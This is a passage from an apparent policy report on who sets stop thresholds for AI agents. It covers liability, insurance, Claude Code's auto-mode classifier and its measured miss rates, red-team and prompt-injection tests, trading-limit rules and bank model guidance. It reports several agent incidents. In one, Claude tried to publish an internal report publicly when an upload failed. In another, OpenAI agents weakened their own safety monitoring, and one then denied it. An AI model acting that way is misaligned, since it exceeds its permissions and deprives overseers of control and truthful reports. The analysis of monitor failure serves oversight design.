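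Such a contract is harmless, and may even help, if the party that pays also controls the threshold. If the deploying firm sets the payment cap, it should bear the cost of setting it badly. The contract causes problems when only the developer can fix the fault, as when a model ignores its instructions to stop. The developer then considers only 6% of the loss, while the firm that considers the other 94% can't retrain the model.

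Interface would make liability follow control, as British law does for self-driving cars. When the car drives itself, its occupant is no longer responsible, and an insurer pays the victim quickly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. Interface's brief sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. Users would remain largely liable at the lowest two, and developers would bear more liability as autonomy rises. Tying liability to autonomy makes sense for a car, where the occupant has little to decide. It fits the invoice agent less well, because a highly autonomous agent can still have a payment cap that the customer chose. A court would do better to ask who controlled the threshold that failed.

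The European directive bars a manufacturer from using these contracts to reduce what it owes an injured person. Companies may still agree among themselves who pays, and a manufacturer that uses a small company's software in its product can give up its right to recover money from that company. The small company would then have little financial reason to improve a bad threshold, unless it feared losing the customer.

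### How insurers have responded

Insurance can weaken a firm's incentive to keep its threshold strict. If an insurer pays for missed stops and charges every customer the same premium, the firm loses little by loosening its threshold. A premium that depended on the threshold would solve this, but insurers have few past claims to base it on. Many losses may also occur at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole production run of defective goods.

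Until recently, ordinary business policies covered AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who saw more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that by August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no state-licensed insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. That count doesn't show how many firms have lost cover.

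These exclusions affect general liability policies, which pay for harm to other people, so they matter more to a pump maker than to a firm that pays a forged invoice. That firm would look to its crime or cyber policy. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most cyber insurers were clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions. But most cyber policies are written for security events such as break-ins, and there is no break-in when an agent uses the firm's own password to pay a forger. Some insurers may say that cyber policies don't cover an agent's costly decision if the agent worked as designed.

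If an insurance policy excludes a loss, the firm has to cover it itself, which makes a solvent firm more careful. If the firm couldn't pay a large judgment, the exclusion mainly reduces what the victim gets.

Insurers can also ask for safeguards directly. The startup Harbor raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would in effect set part of the threshold. Such an insurer has a reason to prevent missed stops, but the customer bears the losses from needless ones, so the insurer may block too much unless customers can leave easily.

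### Several makers, one injury

Automated insulin delivery is a case where several companies share one safety function. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. In *Interoperability in Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, written for the diabetes charity JDRF, Novacheck, Burnett and Brinson (2019) examined the legal risks. They are lawyers advising manufacturers, which affects their advice but makes them a good guide to how manufacturers respond to lawsuits.

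In a closed system, one company makes the sensor, algorithm and pump, or several companies agree beforehand who will pay if something goes wrong. In an interoperable system, patients may combine parts from companies that have no contract with each other. Each part must meet set criteria, but the combination may be untested. If the sensor reads slightly high, the algorithm chooses a dose near the top of its range and the pump delivers slightly too much, the patient could collapse even with every part within its own tolerance.

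The patient's lawyers then have good reason to sue all three companies, and a jury may divide the fault by percentages. Most US states have abolished or limited the rule that let a victim collect full damages from any one defendant. In Wisconsin, for example, a company with less than 51% of the fault pays only its own share. If each maker expected to pay a fixed third of every loss, it would prefer a threshold three times too high. Dividing damages by fault weakens this effect because a careful maker pays less, but only if the court can tell which maker was careful. The European directive lets the victim collect full damages from any one liable company, which protects the patient if another has gone bankrupt.

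Novacheck and colleagues recommend that devices keep a secure record of every message, input and command, like an aircraft's black box. Such a record may prove the patient's case, but in their experience accurate records usually help the defence. An invoice agent needs a similar log. If the model misread the bank details, the checking program had a high cap and the bank accepted the transfer anyway, no one can tell these failures apart without a log.

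### Official approval and industry custom

Government approval can block a lawsuit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law barred state-law claims over the design, manufacture and labelling of a balloon catheter that had burst during a heart procedure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding route. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed such claims over a device cleared through a lighter route, which mainly tests whether a device is equivalent to one already on sale.

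These rulings change who sets the threshold in practice. The maker of a fully approved pump generally can't change its design without the FDA's permission, and an injured patient can't sue on the ground that a lower dose limit would have been safer. The patient can still sue if the pump departed from the approved design. Otherwise, the limit stays until the FDA or the manufacturer changes it. That may be acceptable if the FDA examined the limit closely and keeps it under review. If it did not, approval has removed the threat of lawsuits over the limit without replacing it with careful oversight. Makers who use the lighter route have more freedom to change the limit, but they can still be sued if they choose badly.

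Under Europe's directive, complying with official rules protects a manufacturer less. Compliance is a defence only when the legal requirement itself caused the defect. If the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Following industry practice is a weaker defence than approval. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio to receive storm warnings, and hardly any tug company supplied one. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a firm can't defend a $10,000 payment cap merely by showing that its competitors use the same figure.

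Novacheck and colleagues likewise treat compliance with industry standards as helpful evidence but generally not a complete defence. The rules vary by state, so proof that a product matched the state of the art is an absolute defence in Nebraska but only creates a presumption in Indiana. Novacheck and colleagues also warn that breaking one's own standards is especially damaging in court. A firm that writes down a $2,000 limit and then lets its agent pay $5,000 gives the victim a strong argument that a vague policy would not have provided. Fear of lawsuits may therefore discourage firms from writing thresholds down unless somebody else requires it.

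### Whether liability alone is enough

Liability works best when the harm is large and visible and a court can quickly trace it to a firm that can pay. Many agent errors don't meet these conditions. Suppose the invoice firm bears a quarter of each loss, and outsiders recover the remainder in one case out of three. The firm then expects to bear half of each loss on average, so it prefers a threshold of 0.11%, which is better than 0.22% but still twice the right level. Tripling the damages would correct the threshold, but lawmakers would need to know that one victim in three recovers, and that rate would be hard to measure for agents.

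Small losses spread over many people are the easiest to ignore. An agent that overcharges 50,000 customers by $4 each causes $200,000 of harm, yet no customer would hire a lawyer to recover $4. A class action can combine the claims, but only if somebody notices the pattern.

Proof is hard even when losses are large. Interface points out that victims may not know they dealt with an agent, and that several companies may have contributed to its behaviour. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents such as employees and brokers, may fail for AI agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which work at great speed and scale. He therefore wants new technical and legal means of making agents visible, with liability as one part of the system. Defendants can also make proof harder.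 Novacheck and colleagues advise employees to discuss complex issues in person rather than in long email chains, although they also want companies to document design disagreements formally.

Judgments also come late. Under the European directive, a victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A firm that discounts future costs at 8% a year values a $10,000 payment due in five years at about $6,800 today. By then it will probably have replaced the model, so it would learn little from the judgment about what threshold to set for the new one.

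Liability can also make a company too cautious when it pays for the harm but others get most of the benefit. Suppose a pump's needless stop costs $5 of a nurse's time and leaves a patient in pain that we value at $50, while an overdose causes a $1 million loss. With a catch rate of 0.9, the pump should stop when the risk exceeds about 1 in 16,000. If each stop costs the manufacturer only $1 in lost sales, it would prefer to stop at 1 in 900,000. Nurses would face many more alarms and might start to dismiss them unread. US courts partly correct for this, since juries often weigh a device's benefits against its risks and may accept more risk from a treatment for a serious disease. But patients will rarely sue over pain from a needless stop, so the manufacturer hears mostly about overdoses.

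Banks have a similar reason for caution. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase said it was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, *'You don't want rogue agents'*, 2026). The bank also warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the losses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The security risks it cited are real, but a bank gains little when a customer's agent pays the electricity bill on time, so it has little reason to work out which payments would be safe.

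## Developers as setters: defaults, blocks and what they can measure

The developer can set a threshold before an agent takes its first action, whereas courts judge one long after the agent has caused harm. The developer also usually has more evidence than any one customer. Suppose an invoice agent makes a particular mistake once in 100,000 payments. The firm in the running example, with 1,000 invoices a month, would see it about once in eight years. A developer with 2,000 customers of that size would have about 20 cases a month to study, if the customers shared their data.

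The developer can also pay for experiments that a mid-sized firm could not afford, and it can deliver an improved check to every customer overnight. Its default settings matter most to firms that have never discussed thresholds, because many of them will keep those settings. But a default has this influence only if users can tolerate it. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before most commands, many users gave it broader permissions or turned the prompts off.

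On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of those questions by default with an automated check, called auto mode, in new sessions on several subscription plans. It published its evidence for the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), with enough detail for outsiders to judge how well a developer can set a threshold for other people.

### How auto mode judges an action

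Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the mode. Commands that only read files, or edit files inside the current project, go ahead, since the programmer can review such edits later. Most other commands go to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve something dangerous.

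The classifier compares the command with more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as mass deletion, switching off logs, searching for passwords and changing shared resources. It then checks whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised that particular action. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up old versions of the code has not authorised it to delete a whole batch of them. The threshold is therefore a set of written rules about kinds of action and consent, rather than a probability. Anthropic wrote the standard rules.

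The check has two stages. Anthropic instructs the first to decide yes or no quickly and to lean towards blocking. Any command it flags goes to the second stage, which reasons through the case and may release it. In tests of the earlier version, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, needless blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The dangerous actions were 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than Anthropic's staff wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages together could be from about 9% to 30%.

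Anthropic has since added "hard denies", categories of action that it designed the classifier never to approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user can still do this, but only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

After a block, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In the earlier version, the program ended the run if no user was present to ask.

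Harmless work should rarely trigger this fallback. If needless blocks were independent, about 5,000 harmless commands would produce twenty of them, and three in a row would occur about once in 16 million tries. In practice errors cluster, because an agent may repeat a command that the classifier has misjudged, but a run of blocks is still good evidence that something is wrong.

The fallback works less well against an agent that keeps attempting something harmful. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past the classifier, its miss rate in the trial described below, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the classifier will tend to judge similar commands alike. Anthropic doesn't explain in either account why it chose three and twenty.

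### The trial with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. They did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

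The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). The classifier's rate stayed level through a session, but people caught about 17% of the commands early on and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With the earlier figures of $5 for a review and $10,000 for a loss, that decline raises the break-even risk from about 0.29% to 1%. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since people who click without reading may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

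With this many testers, chance has little effect on the result. But the testers may not have behaved like people at work. They had no code of their own to lose and no colleagues to answer to, and a programmer guarding a live database would presumably read more carefully. Still, that programmer would have to catch six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier, and even three times their catch rate would be only 41%. The artificial setting probably exaggerates the gap but is unlikely to account for all of it.

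The trial also compared the classifier with people answering a stream of prompts, which is a low standard. Anthropic concedes that the earlier version was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every command carefully. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, whereas many real ones are not. In most of the earlier version's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

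In the trial, combining the testers with the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. A person who saw only a handful of difficult cases a day might do much better, but the trial did not test this.

The classifier is also cheap. Suppose each automated check costs one cent and each needless block costs $5. If the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a check costs about three cents on average, including needless blocks, and the break-even risk for a $10,000 loss falls to about 1 in 300,000. Almost every action that could do serious damage is then worth checking, which would be far too expensive with human reviewers.

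### Comparing real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, with sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7 for severity. At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

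These are shares of flagged sessions, and shares of all sessions could rank the two modes differently. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. The cases counted in these shares would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so manual approval would look slightly safer. The ranking reverses if the system flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates.

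Users also chose their own mode, and the choice may depend on the work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, that he switches out of auto mode for work on live infrastructure and checks each command by hand. If many people do the same, the manual sessions include more of the work in which serious harm is possible, and the comparison makes auto mode look safer than it is. Session length may make it look less safe, because an auto mode session that runs for hours gives the agent more chances to do damage. The production figures agree with the trial, but on their own they would not justify changing a default.

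### Tests by outside companies

Two outside companies have tested auto mode, both by arrangement with Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the stronger classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence for the developer's main advantage, since improvements made in response to one set of failures also helped with others. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo built its attacks to find weaknesses.

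The second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable automatic review, and 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with that review switched on.

The classifier contributed little to Claude's result, because even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The automatic review made far more difference to OpenAI's model, where it cut the attack success rate from 19.03%. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, which is too few to rule out a success rate of a few per cent against new kinds of attack.

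In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to confirm every action, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the trial. He wants more independent confirmation of the injection results, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would make the threshold matter less.

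### One default for unequal stakes

Even perfect measurements would not tell the developer how much each customer has to lose. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 commands, adding the second stage of the two-stage check removes about 810 needless blocks and lets through roughly one more dangerous action. If a needless block costs $5, the second stage saves about $4,000. That is worth the added risk for a programmer who might lose an afternoon's work, but not for a firm that would lose $10,000. A blocked agent often tries another way, so a needless block may cost much less than $5, which would make the second stage even worse for the firm.

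Anthropic knows roughly how often its classifier errs, but not whether a particular database holds practice data or a hospital's prescriptions. The design partly allows for this, since the classifier trusts only the user's current project by default, and customers can add other places they trust or more actions they want blocked. Anthropic also recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

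Some customers have found the standard rules too loose for part of their work. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers ban the most dangerous commands outright. Both are technology companies with staff who understand the settings, but a developer can't assume that the customers with the most at stake will adjust them.

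For an invoice agent, the developer would know even less. Claude Code's rules rely on features that most programming projects share, such as the difference between a private and a public code store. Firms share no comparable feature that distinguishes a new supplier from a forger. A developer could still set a useful default, such as holding any payment to a supplier whose bank details have changed since the last invoice. But it could not choose one payment cap that suits both a corner shop and a shipyard.

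### The developer sells uninterrupted work

Alongside its safety figures, Anthropic announced that at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Vorwerck adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. The most productive programmers may have adopted auto mode first, so it may not have caused the whole 25% increase. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful work.

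The safety figures may still be right, and a check that catches more harm while interrupting people less is better for everyone. The developer's interests diverge from its customers' when it can no longer improve both and must choose between more needless stops and more missed ones. It gets complaints about needless stops straight away, but under a contract like the one in the last chapter, the customer bears most of the cost of missed stops.

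The developer then has a reason to loosen the threshold further than its customers would want. It also has a reason to be stricter, because one widely reported disaster could damage its reputation and drive off more customers than years of smooth running would attract. Anthropic has also stopped charging subscribers for running the classifier, so they can't save money by turning it off.

The same interests affect the evidence. Anthropic designed or commissioned all the measurements above and published them to support a product launch. It also disclosed some unflattering results, including the 17% miss rate, which a company interested only in sales would have left out. The gap in the trial is large enough that the classifier probably beats habitual clicking. Smaller differences, such as those in the production comparison, need confirmation from someone who doesn't sell the product.

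### OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules

OpenAI leaves more of the decision to its business customers. *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for companies that build on its models, advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions because OpenAI's monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work. The monitoring can stop some conversations but only sends alerts about others, and it does not cover one of the company's programming interfaces.

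The monitoring also runs alongside the agent, whereas auto mode checks a command before it runs. An action may already be complete when the monitoring identifies a problem, and OpenAI warns that stopping the agent doesn't undo it. An invoice agent might send one forged payment before it is blocked from sending the next. OpenAI tells customers not to retry the blocked work automatically and to have the responsible person review what the agent has already done. The advice on human approval leaves the choice to the customer, who knows which payments are consequential, but it doesn't protect a customer who ignores it.

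On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the draft covers the chain of command and guardrails for agents. Under the priorities it sets, a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026).

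An incident inside Anthropic shows what such a rule could change. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. If the company had a rule against publishing internal reports, an agent that followed Microsoft's draft would have told the user that the upload had failed. Claude Code's agent also receives instructions not to work around a block, but only after the classifier has blocked something.

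Microsoft's rule would leave some tasks unfinished, which conflicts with a developer's interest in selling completed work. Microsoft published the draft before using it in training, so nobody can yet tell how well its models will follow it. The rule also doesn't set a threshold. If an invoice agent fails a task rather than exceed a payment cap, someone still has to choose the cap.

Training of this kind also relies on the agent to apply the rule to itself. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, and that one then denied it. An agent could reinterpret its stop threshold in the same way, so the developer should enforce the threshold outside the agent.

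## Deploying firms as setters: the example of trading and bank models

Deploying firms can each set a payment cap that fits their own risks, whereas a developer can't choose one cap that fits them all. Suppose a hospital and an events company use the same invoice agent. The hospital has bought from the same suppliers for twenty years and receives one forgery in 10,000 invoices, while the events company hires new suppliers every week and receives one in 100. If a review costs $5, reviewers catch 90% of forgeries and a forgery costs the amount of the invoice, then by the break-even formula the hospital should review invoices above about $56,000 and the events company those above about $560. A cap based on the average of the two would be much too low for the hospital and much too high for the events company.

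The deploying firm also knows which supplier will halt deliveries over a late payment, and how much it could lose in a day and still pay wages. But it gains most directly when the agent works faster, so its choice of threshold may reflect that gain as much as its knowledge.

Financial regulators have dealt with this problem for more than a decade. In the EU and the US, they require trading firms to limit automated trading. The rules specify who controls the limits but let each firm choose the numbers. Most trading programs are simpler than an agent built on a language model, but they also act without anyone approving each step, and their mistakes can cost millions within minutes.

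### Limits that EU law requires without giving a number

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which the industry calls RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 15 requires these firms to check orders before they enter the market.

A price collar blocks any order priced outside a set range. If a share trades at €50 and the collar is 5%, it blocks an order to sell at €40. The firm must apply collars over a period as well as to single orders, which should catch a program that moves the price in small steps. Separate caps limit an order's value and volume, because a million shares in a tiny company may cost little and still exceed what buyers will take. A message limit restricts how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends.

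The firm must also have a throttle, which counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a preset number of repeats, the system switches itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. The shutdown doesn't depend on any single order looking wrong, so the throttle works even when the program's model of the market is mistaken.

As a last resort, the firm needs "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, though not to reverse completed trades. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains in its 2017 answer *Kill functionality* that a firm with several trading systems must be able to withdraw all these orders with a single decision, but doesn't need one physical button to do it.

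Article 15 gives no figure for any of these limits. The firm must base its market and credit limits on its own capital, strategy, experience and risk tolerance, among other things. The numbers RTS 6 does give mostly concern how well the controls work. For instance, alerts must appear within five seconds of an event, and once a year the firm must test its systems with twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

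The regulation is stricter about who may change a limit. If the firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, the risk management function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. The exception must be temporary and can cover only a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The trader and an independent risk function must watch the trading in real time. Each year the risk function writes a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior management approves. The firm must record who made each material change to its trading software and who approved it.

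A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for meeting these duties. Under an equivalent rule for agents, a deploying firm could not blame the developer's default if a regulator asked why the agent's payment cap was so high.

### The broker's own threshold in the United States

The US counterpart is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any check. The rule requires a broker to set credit thresholds for its customers and a capital threshold for itself in advance, and to reject orders that would exceed them. It must also reject duplicate orders and orders with an obviously wrong price or size. As in Europe, firms choose the numbers themselves, and the SEC requires only that they be "appropriate".

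These credit and capital thresholds apply to the combined total, so a customer can't avoid them by splitting a large order into small ones. With a few exceptions, the broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, so neither a customer nor the company that sold the broker its software can loosen them. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

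RTS 6 has a similar arrangement for firms that let clients trade through their systems. The firm must run its own checks separately from the client's, and only the firm may change the limits in its checks. Each order therefore has to pass two thresholds, only one of which the client controls. An invoice agent's payments could likewise have to pass the deploying firm's cap and then a separate cap at the firm's bank.

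### Knight Capital: a threshold connected to nothing

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares when a software error nearly destroyed it on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's October 2013 account, Knight had installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and on the missed server the setting switched that function on again.

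That function split customers' orders into smaller ones and kept sending them. It should have stopped when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested the function afterwards. In about 45 minutes, the server sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

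Knight had a threshold, a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders, so exceeding it did not stop them. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen and produced no automatic alerts. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed those emails as warnings, and staff didn't generally read them.

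A more cautious number would have made no difference, but even a very lax one would have prevented most of the damage if it had been connected to the orders. The server sent about 19,000 orders for each customer order. Suppose ten was normal, and Knight had carelessly set a throttle at 1,000 orders per customer order. The server would have stopped after at most 212,000 orders, about 5% of the actual total. If losses were proportional to orders, Knight would have lost about $24 million.

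Speed also mattered, because Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. An alert within five seconds, as RTS 6 now requires, would have arrived before the loss reached $1 million, but if a person had then taken five minutes to find the fault, Knight would have lost about $50 million more. Knight's staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, whereas an automatic halt would not have required them to diagnose the fault first.

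The chief executive's 2012 certification did not help Knight either. The SEC found it defective because it described the firm's processes for complying without certifying that the controls complied. Knight would have learned more from testing whether an order above the limit would be rejected.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one click

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the 2024 notices of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the trader entered the figure in the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. The business had working blocks, but they did not cover the whole order.

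Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, 24 times the intended amount, before the trader cancelled the order. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

The trader had seen a warning in a pop-up window that listed 711 messages. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss all the messages without reading the rest. The firm had no hard block that would have rejected the basket as a whole, and its real-time monitoring was too slow to escalate the alerts.

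Any cap on the whole basket would have worked, even one of $100 billion, which is higher than any sensible firm would choose. Fewer warnings might also have worked if the window had shown the total on one line. Both failures were thousands of times larger than what the firm intended, so the exact threshold hardly matters as long as it applies to the total and a person in a hurry can't override it. This helps explain why regulators can let the firm choose the number and still prevent disasters of this kind.

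It also limits what we can learn from the two cases. We can't tell from either one whether firms set good limits for errors of 20% or 50%, which are more common and don't make the news. We also can't tell how many disasters the rules have prevented, since an order that a hard block rejects rarely becomes public.

### ESMA's 2026 guidance on blocks and AI

The sale coincided with a sudden fall in Nordic share prices. Afterwards, ESMA and national regulators reviewed how firms in the EU check their orders. They found that most firms had built the checks into their trading, but practices often differed and were "not always robust". In February 2026, ESMA published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing is non-binding guidance for supervisors, but it is the clearest official description of what a firm should do when it sets its own thresholds.

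Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft warnings at lower levels. A limit that the trading desk can override doesn't count as a hard block. Trading, risk management and compliance should set its level together, and traders should not be able to get around it by splitting a blocked order. To dismiss a soft warning, a trader should have to take an active step, such as retyping the order's details. Citigroup's trader might have noticed the mistake while retyping them.

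When software splits a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, ESMA expects the firm to apply its limits to both and to keep a running total of the child orders. Knight had no running total, and Citigroup had no block on the full parent order. The invoice agent needs both checks too, or it could pay out a large sum in small parts.

The firm still chooses the level of each limit, but it has to justify that choice. It should document its method, support it with quantitative data and count how often each limit triggers. If it uses another company's trading software, it should take an active part in setting the limits rather than accept the supplier's. It must also be able to suspend the software without the supplier's consent, a right worth including in any contract for an AI agent.

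RTS 6 and the directive behind it don't specifically address AI. ESMA notes that some firms now use AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals, which conventional software turns into orders, often without a person in between. It asks firms to consider the full range of signals the AI might produce when they set their limits. A firm can do this without understanding why the AI produced a signal, because the hard block applies to the resulting order. Similarly, a payment cap on an invoice agent works regardless of the agent's reasoning.

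AI makes gradual change harder to control. A firm must retest its algorithm after a material change, but a series of small recalibrations may add up to a material change that nobody has tested. ESMA lists retraining a model and changing a threshold among the changes after which a firm should consider new tests. A deploying firm could likewise consider new tests when its developer updates the model behind an agent, because the firm's error-rate figures would describe the old model even though the cap was unchanged.

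### Who checks the number inside a bank

Trading rules mostly limit amounts. Banks also use thresholds on estimated risk, which are closer to the probability p in the break-even formula. For example, a fraud model might score each card payment from 0 to 1, and the bank might hold every payment that scores above 0.8. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and a small error in the model could make it a poor choice.

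From 2011, US banks followed guidance on such models from the Federal Reserve, which called it SR 11-7, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two regulators asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, document how each one worked and have people who neither built nor used a model validate it. Validation meant examining the theory behind the model, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with outcomes.

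The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people able to get a model changed. It said this depends on their incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus rises with the number of approved payments has the wrong incentive. A junior analyst may find the fault but lack the influence to get the threshold changed. ESMA applies similar reasoning to trading and doesn't consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders.

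In the invoice firm, the manager whose targets depend on paying suppliers quickly should therefore not approve the cap alone. Formal independence may not be enough, since banks sometimes set alert limits to suit the number of staff available (see the chapter on throughput).

On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The new guidance, announced in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the main principles, including validation and monitoring, but sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2.

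The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Its definition of a model leaves out simple rule-based software. If a bank used the invoice agent with a $10,000 cap, the guidance would cover neither the agent, because it is agentic, nor the cap, because it is a simple rule. It would still cover the fraud model, which is an older and better understood technology.

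There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that validation under the old guidance suited models with a fixed formula and a measurable error, and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployments. The article objects, however, that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. It adds that the old guidance was nominally voluntary, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that it was in effect a rule. Banks may therefore expect examiners to ask for independent challenge of agents even if the new text does not require it.

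The agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future", but do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. Their September request for comments covered a different subject, banks' dealings with outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). The federal agencies had spent the year excluding agents from their guidance. In September a group of state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

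### What examiners ask

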